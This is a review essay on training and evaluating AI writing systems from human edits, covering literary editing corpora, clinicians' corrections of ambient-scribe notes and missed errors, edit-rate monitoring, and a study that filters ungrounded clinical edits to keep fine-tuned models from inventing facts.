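Because the researchers knew who made each edit, they could correct for harsh and generous scorers. They could also give everyone the same definitions and assign the same paragraph to several people. The professionals who labelled the pairs in *Beyond Correctness* went further and first spent eight hours agreeing on how to score, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). In an ordinary log, by contrast, one person may be fixing errors while another is following a house style or hurrying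 to finish.

Relying on professional writers limits the size of the dataset. LAMP took two and a half months to collect. The writers earned $100 for every 25 paragraphs, so their pay for the whole corpus was only about $4,200, but finding enough skilled people is harder than finding the money. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 43,827 pairs of stories with readers' preferences from Reddit. These preferences aren't edits, but people recorded them for their own reasons, which made a much larger dataset possible. Models trained on this data agreed with readers 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general model.

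The writers who edited the LAMP paragraphs had no publication deadline or reader to satisfy, and they found the work repetitive. Editors who are paid to find faults may also correct things that other people would leave. When participants in the study by Baumler and colleagues edited AI drafts of their own vows and apologies, they removed only 23% of the em dashes, even though many people see these as a sign of AI writing.

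The writers could also invent details when editing fiction. By a rough automatic measure, about 30% of the edits that weren't deletions changed the meaning. In one, a vague phrase about "unsaid words" became "She hadn't told them her boyfriend was black". Nothing in the draft supported this detail, but it makes the story more specific and can't be false in fiction. Adding unsupported details to a factual document would be dangerous.

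### Whose taste the score reflects

A few writers' preferences could easily become the standard for everyone. Five of the 18 writers edited 57% of the paragraphs in LAMP, and all 18 had a similar education. WQRM's developers also built some of their own assumptions into a later version. To teach it about good human writing, they added 100 paragraphs by acclaimed authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each scored 7.5. That version also gave high scores to other acclaimed authors, but this is evidence of good judgment only if one already accepts the developers' ranking.

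The writers agreed to some extent. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, and the passages they marked overlapped by 0.57 on average, where 1 would be complete agreement. The average fell to 0.23 when they also had to choose the same category of problem. One writer called a comparison between some numbers and "an unsolvable riddle" a cliché and rewrote it, while another considered it redundant and deleted it. Five copy-editors in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) also disagreed mainly about labels and much less about which passages were bad. Agreement on the ranking of edited paragraphs was 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1.

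This much agreement suggests that the writers share a standard, but other readers may not share it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had MFA-trained writers and prompted AI models imitate famous authors, then asked people which version was better without revealing its source. The 28 MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human versions, while 516 college-educated general readers leaned towards the AI ones. Agreement was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

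General readers hardly agree with one another, so a single score is a poor summary of what they like. This may be why WQRM did no better than chance on texts judged by the public. WQRM makes more sense as a tool for literary editors than as a universal measure of quality. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a model that comments on fiction is similarly limited, because it follows the consensus of the people who annotated its training data.

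### Learning from finished books instead

The same experiment suggests that edits may not be the best way to teach a model to write well. Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that expert readers preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models, but preferred the AI version in 62% after fine-tuning. The AI detector identified 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models.

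A model can learn what strong prose looks like from books and how to repair a weak paragraph from LAMP. Fine-tuning on books and generating the text cost a median of only $81 per author. But the task was to imitate a known author in at most 450 words, with the content supplied. Many authors also object to companies training on their books. Edits are still useful for finding specific faults in a draft, or when there is no large body of work to imitate.

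Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told the expert readers which texts came from AI and interviewed 21 of them. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own expertise. Yet in blind comparisons of human writing with the fine-tuned model's, their agreement on quality had risen from 0.41 to 0.67.

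## What clinicians change in AI-drafted notes and what they miss

The job of the writers who corrected the LAMP paragraphs was to find faults, whereas a clinician correcting a note mostly wants to finish it and see the next patient. Any mistake the clinician misses becomes part of the medical record.

Most AI-drafted notes come from ambient scribes, the kind of software in the knee example at the start. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) describes one used in clinics at the University of Pennsylvania. The clinician asked everyone in the room for consent and started recording in a phone app. After the visit, the software usually drafted some or all of the note's standard sections in less than a minute, including the history of present illness (the patient's account of the problem), the physical exam,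 and the assessment and plan (what the clinician thinks is wrong and what should happen next). The clinician then corrected the draft and signed it.

With the scribe, the 46 clinicians spent an average of 8.2 minutes on notes per appointment, down from 10.3, although the total length of their notes grew by about a fifth. One clinician reported saving 15 minutes a day, but another spent at least as long checking and correcting the drafts as writing notes without them.

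### How much of the draft survives

In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, physicians signed 14.9% of 960 notes without changing a word. They changed 9.0% of the words in the median note. The median was similar for family doctors and internists but was 34.4% for ear, nose and throat specialists, based on only 21 notes.

The same physicians found no problem in 68% of the 356 drafts they rated, yet about 85% of the notes whose edits were measured had at least one change. The two samples aren't the same, but the gap suggests that a lot of editing has little to do with errors. In 5.3% of the rated drafts, though, physicians found an error that could have badly harmed the patient if nobody had corrected it, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that was not part of the doctor's plan.

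In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 AI-drafted note sections from the University of California, Irvine, with the final versions by 241 clinicians. They counted only the lay and clinical terms listed in a dictionary. The final sections contained 28% fewer lay terms than the drafts and 29% fewer clinical ones, so clinicians seem mainly to have cut text.

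Which section changed most depends on the measure. The history lost the most lay terms, about 19 per section, and the results section lost the largest share of them, 73%. The assessment and plan gained the most clinical terms, about nine per section. Direct swaps of a lay term for its clinical equivalent, such as "high blood pressure" for "hypertension", accounted for only about 1.2% of the lay terms clinicians removed, so an AI scribe that learned only these swaps would save them little work.

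By contrast, the emergency doctors in the study by Akhlaghi and colleagues mostly added text. They added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. *KnowBench* (Kang and Zhang, 2026), a paper from the scribe company Knowtex, proposes measuring editing by the share of the draft that survives into the signed note, which does not count added text. For Knowtex's own product, that share was 97.99% across more than a million visits in 13 specialties.

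That measure ignores anything the clinician had to add. By the same formula, the Melbourne drafts would score about 95%, even though the doctors added 18,140 words to drafts totalling 44,589. Kang and Zhang recognise this, and their protocol requires vendors to report what share of the final note the system wrote, but they withheld this figure for their own product. They also concede that readers can't tell whether clinicians kept useful clinical content or template text they never meant to edit.

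### What the edits are about

Guo and colleagues studied what 73 clinicians in 33 specialties changed in 200 notes from Irvine, drafted by two vendors' scribes. They chose only notes that had been edited, so the sample can't show how often clinicians edit. Eight coders grouped the changes into 713 units of one or more sentences and labelled each unit with every subject it covered.

| Subject of the change | Share of edit units |
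|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Name, age or other identifying details | 8.8% |
| Lay or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy or politeness | 3.1% |

Clinicians mainly change clinical content. In one draft, the clinician changed the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" twice a day to 500 mg twice a day. In another, the clinician changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit. A hand surgeon replaced a general description of symptoms with findings for each finger.

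However, a change to clinical content doesn't necessarily correct an error. Guo and colleagues had no recordings to check the drafts against, so they couldn't tell whether a clinician who entered a new dose was fixing a transcription error, adding a dose looked up afterwards, or changing the prescription. The coders' agreement was also only moderate (0.568, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between the rows mean little.

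*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports that changes in certainty were uncommon, but that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added hedging more often than they removed it. The size and direction of the shift varied between vendors, so some of it probably reflects how confidently a particular vendor's drafts are worded.

### Why clinicians make these changes

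To find out the reasons for these edits, members of the Irvine team interviewed 30 clinicians in early 2026 and showed them examples from the earlier work (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). Half were in primary care and half were specialists. Most had used the scribe in more than 50 visits, so the sample largely excludes people who had tried it and given up.

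Seventeen of the 30 participants talked about correcting errors. AI scribes misheard the names of uncommon drugs and mixed up who was speaking. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy orders, because a nurse had come into the room to ask about them.

Twenty-five clinicians described edits for billing or legal reasons. An oncologist had to list far more detail about consent than anyone would naturally say to a patient, "just to be able to bill". A neurosurgeon made sure the history recorded how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had tried, because insurers require this before they approve an operation. For legal protection, one clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus".

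In 25 interviews, clinicians also described editing notes to fit the customs of their specialty. Rheumatologists wanted the note to grade disease activity as low, moderate or high, and one specialist complained that the drafts sounded like an internist's. Another reason for editing, given by 26 clinicians, was to make notes sound more professional or quicker to review. Some of these edits follow common practice, such as writing "patient denies melena" when the patient has said no to a question about black stool, while others reflect personal taste, such as a preference for bullet points.

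These numbers count people who mentioned a reason, not edits, so they don't show that billing causes more editing than errors do. But the range of reasons shows how little the text of an edit reveals about why it was made. For example, a clinician might add "likely" before a diagnosis for any of three reasons, and the edit pair would be the same. The scribe may have made an error by recording the clinician's spoken "possibly" as fact. The clinician may also be protecting against a lawsuit, or following the convention that "neuropathy due to diabetes" needs a "likely" because other causes are always possible.

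The reason for an edit matters if a developer wants a model to learn from it. Several clinicians wanted scribes to hedge by default, but a model that learned to add "likely" everywhere would make confirmed diagnoses look doubtful. Billing edits could teach a model to include details that support a higher charge, even if they never came up in the visit. The next section covers a taxonomy meant to sort edits before they are used for training.

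### Errors that survive review

Of the 207 clinicians with more than ten sections in the data from Cho and colleagues, four never changed any of the terms in the dictionary. These clinicians may have been fully satisfied with the drafts or may not have read them, and the log would look the same in either case.

Many health systems now also use AI to draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice errors in such drafts by planting some. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 simulated messages with AI drafts, and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Fourteen drafts were sound and four contained an error.

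Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists four AI drafts that contained errors. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not identify the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

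Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and on average a physician missed two-thirds of them. Only one physician dealt with all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least four others edited it and still left the error in, which means that an edit doesn't prove the physician read the draft carefully.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The sample is small, and doctors may take more care with real patients whose history they know. All the physicians worked from drafts, so it's unclear how many would have missed the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves. Still, the artificial setting alone probably doesn't explain an error rate this high.

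Biro and colleagues attribute the misses partly to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output over one's own judgment. A plausible draft also suggests an answer before the physician has thought of alternatives. They add that people become less vigilant as a system becomes more reliable, and most of the drafts in the experiment were fine. Improving the drafts may therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

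Review still does some good. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed speech recognition notes. Those errors may be easier to spot, though, because they often leave words that make no sense. The paper also says that omissions are particularly hard to catch, since the reader has to notice what is missing. The drafts about the blood clot and the sick child both had this problem.

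*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applied an automated error checker to drafts written for 1,570 messages in real use. The 132 drafts that clinicians used had an average of 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded, so the decision to use a draft is some evidence of its quality. A few subtle errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used. Failure to escalate a patient's care, for example, was 1.1 percentage points more frequent, but that is a difference of only one or two cases in 132 messages.

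*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* argues that formal responsibility for a note should not be confused with effective control over its errors. Developers can confuse the two when they build a training set. If a developer logged all 20 physicians' replies from the draft that missed the blood clot, at least 13 of the final texts would still contain the error. Supervised fine-tuning on them would teach the model to repeat it about two times in three. A reward based on the amount of editing would be no better.

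Training on preference pairs, which leave out untouched drafts, would do less damage. If a physician missed an error but edited something else in the draft, both versions would contain the error, so a model would learn almost nothing about it from comparing them. But no method could learn from the log that something was an error if no physician noticed it.

An error can return even without any training, because the Knowtex system uses the previous visit's signed note when it drafts the next one. If a clinician signs a note with a wrong diagnosis, the diagnosis may appear in the next draft, and the clinician has less reason to question something they have already signed. Kang and Zhang acknowledge that text carried forward this way contributes to their 97.99%.

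### Watching the edit rate over time

A hospital can't ask physicians to rate every note indefinitely, but software can continuously track how much they edit. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of notes that physicians edit heavily and the share they leave untouched for early signs that their vigilance has changed.

A hospital that tracks only a few fixed measures may miss a change nobody expected. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, propose a monitor that learns what to look for as data arrive, and tested it on data that included some from a scribe in clinical use. The monitor starts with a calibration set, a sample of notes from before any change. Before each new note arrives, it bets some of its imaginary wealth on a guess about what has changed.

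Suppose clinicians left the plan untouched in 40% of the calibration notes, and the monitor bets that this has become more common. At a moderate stake, each new note with an untouched plan multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.3, and each one with an edited plan multiplies it by 0.8. If the rate is still 40%, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1, so the wealth isn't expected to grow. If the rate has risen to 70%, the average is 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.15, and the wealth grows quickly.

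Since a change could begin at any time, the monitor also adds one new unit of wealth before each note. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as 100. If nothing has changed, the wealth grows by an average of one unit per note, so with a threshold of 100, false alarms should average at least 100 notes apart. This guarantee is exact only for a very large calibration set, but Zhou and colleagues found that 30 examples were enough in practice. In one version, a language model proposes the guesses in words, so staff can read what seems to have changed.

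A drop in edits doesn't show why clinicians are editing less. In the scribe data, some kinds of edit became rarer after a model update made the drafts more concise, which looks like a real improvement. But clinicians who had stopped reading closely would also make fewer edits. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* reports that the average number of revisions among doctors using an AI writing assistant fell from 1.36 to 1.26, and treats this as a sign that the AI did not harm the documentation. However, the change did not differ significantly from the one in the control group, and less careful review could also have produced it.

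The Irvine interviews suggest two more reasons the edit rate could fall even if the model stayed the same and clinicians read its notes just as carefully. Clinicians learned to say things aloud so that the scribe would record them, such as "It looks like there's a rash on your right arm" when a patient merely pointed. Some also stopped using the scribe for sections it handled badly.

### Telling better drafts from careless reading

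Review time is the easiest additional thing to measure. Akhlaghi and colleagues assumed a reading speed of about 240 words a minute, at which a typical 168-word draft takes 42 seconds. A clinician who signs it after five seconds can't have read it properly. Kang and Zhang recommend looking for few edits combined with almost no review time, although they published no review times for their own product.

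Measuring time can also reveal work that edit counts don't capture. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that clinicians in a network of emergency departments typed 722 fewer characters in each AI-assisted note. But among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without AI, it found no significant difference in active editing time, with medians of 19.2 and 18.4 minutes. Clinicians may have typed less but spent the saved time reading the draft. A long review doesn't prove that the clinician noticed anything, though, and a note can stay open while the clinician does something else.

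A better test is to audit a random sample of notes against the recordings, including notes that nobody edited. The auditor needs to count errors in both the draft and the signed version. With invented numbers for 100 notes, the results might look like this:

| | Errors in drafts | Errors corrected | Errors left in signed notes | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 15 | 5 | 75% |
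| July, if the drafts improved | 8 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| July, if clinicians read less carefully | 20 | 6 | 14 | 30% |

Corrections fall from 15 to 6 in both July scenarios, but the signed notes are safer in one and much more dangerous in the other. Knowtex says it audits a sample of signed notes for factual consistency, but it keeps the results internal. An audit needs recordings, which a hospital may not want to keep for privacy reasons, and a recording can't show what the clinician saw during the exam or learned in the corridor. Someone other than the note's author should do the audit, because the author may overlook the same error twice.

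Comparing groups of users could help where audits are too expensive. If a model update improved the drafts, new and experienced users should both edit less from the day it arrived. If experienced users gradually edited less while the model stayed the same, that would suggest fading attention or clearer speech. Hospitals could tell these apart by giving clinicians a fixed set of test drafts with planted errors every few months, as Biro and colleagues did once, since speaking more clearly wouldn't help anyone find a planted error. Requiring a minimum amount of editing, an idea that comes up later with police reports, would not solve the problem, because people can meet the minimum by changing a few harmless words.

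## Training on clinicians' edits without teaching the model to invent facts

Suppose an AI system drafts a hospital discharge summary from a patient's earlier notes. The doctor sees in a separate laboratory system that the patient's potassium was 3.1 that morning, adds the result to the draft, and signs it. The edit is correct and useful, but it's ungrounded because the result isn't in the notes. If a developer trains the model to produce the signed summary from those notes, the model may later add a plausible potassium result that nobody measured to another patient's summary.

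Jeong and colleagues at the scribe company Abridge, Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University published a study of this problem in 2026. They propose finding such edits in the training data and undoing them before training the model.

### Treating every edit as correct

An earlier project with Abridge had used all of the clinicians' edits. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) used 215 AI-drafted notes from ten physicians' visits. The physicians or their human scribes had edited the notes during their work, without instructions from the researchers.

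Their method, called SALT, lines up the draft with the final text and treats each word according to what happened to it. For example, if a clinician changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", then "takes", "one" and "daily" count as rejected. If p is the probability the model gives to a word, the loss is

- −log p for each word in the final text, which makes kept and added words more likely
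- −log(1 − p) for each rejected word, which makes it less likely

If the model gives "daily" a probability of 0.8, the loss for that word is −log(1 − 0.8), or 1.61. Lowering the probability to 0.2 reduces the loss to 0.22.

DPO, by contrast, compares the whole draft with the whole correction, so it also penalizes "patient" and "aspirin" in the draft, even though the correction contains both words. Yao and colleagues think this makes DPO poorly suited to learning from edits, which usually leave most words unchanged. In their test on GPT-2, a very small model, SALT scored 0.394 for word overlap with the edited notes, and the better of two DPO runs scored 0.379.

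In the main experiment, which used a different small model, training on the final texts alone gave an overlap with the edited notes of 57.8 out of 100. Also penalising the rejected words raised this to 58.4, a small gain with overlapping margins of error. Both methods made the model worse at the kind of summary it had originally learned to write. Mixing in some of the original training data, and applying SALT to that as well, fixed this and raised the overlap to 60.4.

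These scores reward a model for resembling the edited notes, whether or not the conversation supports what it writes. In one published example, a clinician expanded "Fish oil" to "Fish oil 2 capsules twice a day", and the transcript contains that dose. If the clinician had looked up the dose after the visit, SALT would have treated the edit the same way, and a model that guessed the dose would have scored higher. Yao and colleagues warned developers to separate corrections of errors from personal preferences, but adding a looked-up dose is neither.

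### Sorting the edits

Jeong and colleagues first break the edits to each note into atomic edits, each the smallest change with a single purpose. If a clinician shortens "fever and cough" to "fever" because nobody mentioned a cough, that is one atomic edit. If the clinician also turns the sentence into a bullet point, that is another, even though both changes affect the same few words.

They then classify each edit in three ways:

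- **Clinical or non-clinical.** A clinical edit changes the medical content. It may correct an error, add something missing, cut an unnecessary detail, make a term more specific or change how certain a statement sounds. A non-clinical edit changes only the layout or style.
- **Grounded or ungrounded.** This distinction applies only to clinical edits. An ungrounded edit, like the potassium result, can be perfectly true.
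- **Global or personal.** Most clinicians would make a global edit to the same draft, while a personal one reflects local habits.

They developed these categories by studying a private collection of 30,000 visits recorded by an ambient scribe between 2023 and 2026 across more than 50 specialties. They looked only at the assessment and plan.

Their estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit comes from this collection. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers reviewed 20 of the flagged notes and confirmed 80% of them. Multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%. With only 20 notes reviewed, the share of correct flags could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, which would put the estimate between about 32% and 54%. The estimate also leaves out any ungrounded edits the model failed to flag. Ungrounded edits are clearly common, but the 45% figure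 is much less precise than it looks.

It is also a share of notes, not edits, so a note with ten supported changes and one unsupported change counts in full. This helps explain why it is so much higher than the figure from the Melbourne emergency department, where about a fifth of the additions to the patient's history had no counterpart in the transcript.

### Filtering one note

The filter relies on what Jeong and colleagues call an edit tagger, which is GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. The tagger receives the draft, the edited version and all the notes the drafting model received. It lists the atomic edits, copies the exact words each one changed, and classifies them.

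Here is an invented example. A patient's hospital notes record pneumonia in the right lung, treatment with the antibiotic ceftriaxone and discharge on day 4. The model drafts:

> The patient was admitted with pneumonia in the left lung and treated with antibiotics. She went home on day 4.

The doctor changes this to:

> - Pneumonia in the right lung, treated with ceftriaxone
> - White cell count normal on the last morning
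> - Home on day 4

The notes contain no blood test from the last morning. An accurate tagger would find four edits.

| Edit | Type | Supported by the notes? | Global or personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "left" becomes "right" | Clinical, error corrected | Yes | Global |
| "antibiotics" becomes "ceftriaxone" | Clinical, more specific | Yes | Global |
| White cell count added | Clinical, addition | No | Global |
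| Sentences become bullet points | Non-clinical | Not applicable | Personal |

The basic filter, called Grounded, reverses only the ungrounded clinical edits. It removes the white cell count and keeps everything else:

> - Pneumonia in the right lung, treated with ceftriaxone
> - Home on day 4

The stricter filter, called Grounded + Global, also reverses personal edits, so the bullet points go too:

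> The patient was admitted with pneumonia in the right lung and treated with ceftriaxone. She went home on day 4.

The developer trains the model on one of these versions, while the patient's real record keeps the white cell count. Reversing an edit means removing what the doctor added, restoring what the doctor deleted, or replacing the doctor's words with the draft's. GPT-5.5 then repairs any broken sentences without changing the content. Skipping these repairs made little difference to the results.

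Restoring the draft's words can reinforce an invented fact. Suppose the model invents a five-day course of treatment, the doctor corrects it to seven days, and the length isn't in the notes. The doctor's correction is ungrounded, so the filter restores "five days" and the model is trained on its own invention. Deleting the claim from the training text would be safer. The filter also checks only what the doctor changed, so any invented fact the doctor overlooked stays in the training text.

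A developer also can't use the filter without the original input. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) describes a scribe for telehealth clinicians. Its developers trained a small model to turn AI-drafted patient histories into the versions clinicians had submitted, but they had not kept the visit transcripts. The model made the histories 17% shorter, but it also removed some pertinent negatives, which are symptoms whose absence helps with the diagnosis. The clinicians may have had good reasons for each of their own cuts, but a developer can't recover those reasons from the draft and the final text alone.

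### Building edits that other researchers can use

Almost no real edit data from clinical products is public. Yao and colleagues could not release theirs for privacy reasons, and Abridge's collection of 30,000 visits is private too. Jeong and colleagues therefore created MIMIC-III-Ext-BHC-Edit by simulating edits on MIMIC-III, a collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Researchers can apply to use MIMIC-III.

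"BHC" stands for brief hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the patient's stay. The researchers took 5,821 admissions and had three small open models draft summaries from each patient's earlier notes. The models were Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion weights), Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each model covered every admission whose notes fit within its input limit.

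GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary that the patient's own doctor had written. It first added, removed and corrected medical details until the content matched, leaving most of the draft's wording in place. It then matched the doctor's style, for example by organising the text by medical problem or using the doctor's abbreviations. Every added fact, including the ungrounded ones, therefore comes from a real doctor's summary.

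Nurse practitioners with hospital experience checked 25 of these edits, with three judging each. By majority vote, they judged all 25 to be reasonable changes for a clinician to make. The content matched the doctor's summary in 21 cases, and the other four edits didn't change the medical content.

Each simulated edit is plausible, but there are far too many. They lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, and the tagger found roughly 25 edits per summary. In the data used by Yao and colleagues, people changed only about 6% of the text. A busy doctor would probably have fixed a few things in the draft and signed it, but the simulation in effect produces the summary a doctor would have written from scratch.

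### Training on raw and filtered edits

Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own edited drafts, using either the raw edits or one of the two filtered versions. They wanted to know whether the models' new summaries contained what doctors would include, and whether the patient's notes supported what the models wrote.

For the first question, Jeong and colleagues needed doctors' summaries without unsupported claims, because a model would otherwise get credit for guessing those claims. Clinicians had already checked the summaries of 100 MIMIC-III patients claim by claim for *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025). Jeong and colleagues kept these patients out of the training data and removed the unsupported claims from their doctors' summaries. For the second question, they also used other admissions that the models had not seen in training.

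The table shows three of the measures for the two models that have detailed results. The first runs from 0 to 1 and compares the medical terms in the model's summary with those in the doctor's. The second is the share of the model's claims that the patient's notes support. The third rates overall accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Model | Training | Match with doctor's terms | Claims supported | Accuracy |
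|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 0.230 | 86.4% | 2.32 |
| Gemma | Raw edits | 0.359 | 79.9% | 2.14 |
| Gemma | Grounded filter | 0.355 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Qwen | None | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.39 |
| Qwen | Raw edits | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.94 |
| Qwen | Grounded filter | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.32 |

Training on raw edits made the models cover more of what doctors write about, but also make things up more often. The share of Qwen's claims with no support in the notes rose from about one in ten before training to one in four after. Llama showed the same pattern. Its match score rose from 0.290 to 0.363, while its accuracy score fell from 2.92 to 1.95.

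With the Grounded filter, Gemma and Qwen kept nearly all of the improvement in matching the doctors' terms and lost little or no factual support. The filter reduced matching only slightly, partly because the researchers scored the models against doctors' summaries from which they had removed unsupported claims. A model therefore couldn't lose much by leaving such claims out. This is the right way to score a system that shouldn't guess, but doctors would still have to add the missing facts by hand.

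The percentages also don't account for the change in summary length. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before training, 280 after training on raw edits and 220 after training on filtered ones. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a summary from the model trained on filtered edits contains about 2.4 times as many unsupported claims as one from the untrained model, even though the percentage is almost the same. A summary from the model trained on raw edits contains more than six times as many. The longer summaries also contain far more true and useful information, but the doctor has to find every false claim before signing.

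Training on summaries the doctors wrote themselves, without an AI draft, also reduced factual support on all three measures for all three models. The danger therefore arises whenever a model learns to reproduce text whose author had information the model lacks, whether or not that text is an edit.

### Removing only some of the ungrounded edits

No tagger will catch every ungrounded edit, so Jeong and colleagues tested what happens when some remain. They reversed a random share of the ungrounded edits in Qwen's training data and trained the model again.

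| Ungrounded edits reversed | Claims supported | Match with doctor's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.3% | 0.380 |
| 30% | 78.3% | 0.382 |
| 50% | 81.1% | 0.372 |
| 75% | 82.8% | 0.376 |
| 100% | 88.0% | 0.371 |

They conclude that an imperfect filter is still worth using, which seems right. But the last quarter of the edits accounts for about 40% of the recovery, so a tagger that misses a quarter of the ungrounded edits loses much of the benefit. A real tagger's mistakes also won't be random. It will probably miss the same kinds of edit repeatedly, and the model would learn those inventions best.

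The stricter filter gave the highest factual support for Qwen and Llama, but the resulting summaries matched the doctors' less well than those from the Grounded filter. One reason is that reversing "personal" edits discards medical details along with stylistic changes such as bullet points. By the tagger's counts, roughly two-thirds of the "personal" edits to Llama's drafts changed clinical content.

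### What the experts found

Eight nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions, judging whether each trained model's summary was better or worse supported by the notes than the untrained model's. Three people made each comparison.

| Training | Better supported | Equal | Worse supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Grounded filter | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Grounded + Global filter | 5 | 1 | 4 |

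Ten admissions is a very small sample, but the contrast between raw edits and the Grounded filter is large and agrees with the automatic scores. The stricter filter's result is harder to interpret because it produced both more wins and more losses than the Grounded filter, and a few different votes could reverse their order. The reviewers were also told to judge only factual support, so the comparison doesn't show which summary a doctor would rather receive.

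### How reliable the tagger is

The researchers compared the tagger's decisions on grounding with the clinicians' labels from VeriFact, using 150 edits for each model. The tagger agreed with the labels on 78% of the edits for Gemma, 80% for Qwen and 75.3% for Llama. It matched nurse practitioners on whether an edit was clinical in 18 of 24 cases.

The tagger matched the nurse practitioners on whether an edit was global or personal in only 13 of 25 cases (52%). That is about what chance would produce, because the researchers chose the sample so that the tagger's labels were split almost evenly between the two. The nurse practitioners were unanimous on only 16 of the 25, which suggests that the distinction itself is unclear. Jeong and colleagues treat these labels as less reliable than the others. Until someone defines the distinction better, the stricter filter is hard to justify. A developer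 who wants to know whether an edit is personal could instead check whether other clinicians make it too, but that requires a real log with user names, not just a single pair of texts.

People also find it hard to judge whether a statement is grounded, which may help explain why agreement was only 78%. Chung and colleagues asked three clinicians to check statements against the patient's record. The clinicians agreed on 88.5% of the individual claims from AI-written summaries but only 73.3% of those from doctors' summaries. When at least one clinician thought the record did not support a claim, agreement fell to about a third. Part of the difficulty is finding the evidence, because the relevant line may be anywhere in dozens of notes.

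People could not check simulated edits at scale. The 25 clinicians in that study spent 1,618 hours on 13,290 statements, at about two and a half minutes per judgement. At that speed, one person would need about an hour to check the 25 or so simulated edits to a single summary.

The choice of tagger also affects the result. The share of supported claims in Qwen's summaries recovered to only 83.5% when Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering, compared with 88.0% when GPT-5.5 did. The two models' decisions to keep or reverse an edit matched in about 82% of cases with the Grounded filter and 70% with the stricter one. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because it had also written the simulated edits. Filtering helped with either model, but a developer shouldn't expect the full recovery on real edits.

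A more basic problem is that the tagger treats an uncertain inference as ungrounded. If a doctor adds a diagnosis that the notes suggest but never state, the filter may remove it. This is reasonable for a summary of a hospital stay, which should mostly report what happened. But the doctor's reasoning is the main content of an assessment and plan, and a model trained without it may learn to copy facts accurately but not to connect them.

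### From simulated edits to a real product

The experiment probably exaggerates how much harm raw edits would do in practice. Real clinicians make far fewer changes, so a real log contains fewer ungrounded additions per note. The experiment's records are also incomplete. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) explain in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* that MIMIC-III includes notes from intensive care but lacks those from ordinary wards, the emergency department, visiting specialists and outpatient clinics. Some facts that look ungrounded were in the hospital's full records, and a product with access to those records could have used them.

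Still, a small number of ungrounded edits seems to be enough to increase unsupported claims. Qwen wrote noticeably more of these claims when three-quarters of the ungrounded edits in its training data were reversed than when all of them were. If about 28% of its edits were ungrounded, as in Llama's training data, reversing three-quarters of those left fewer than two per summary.

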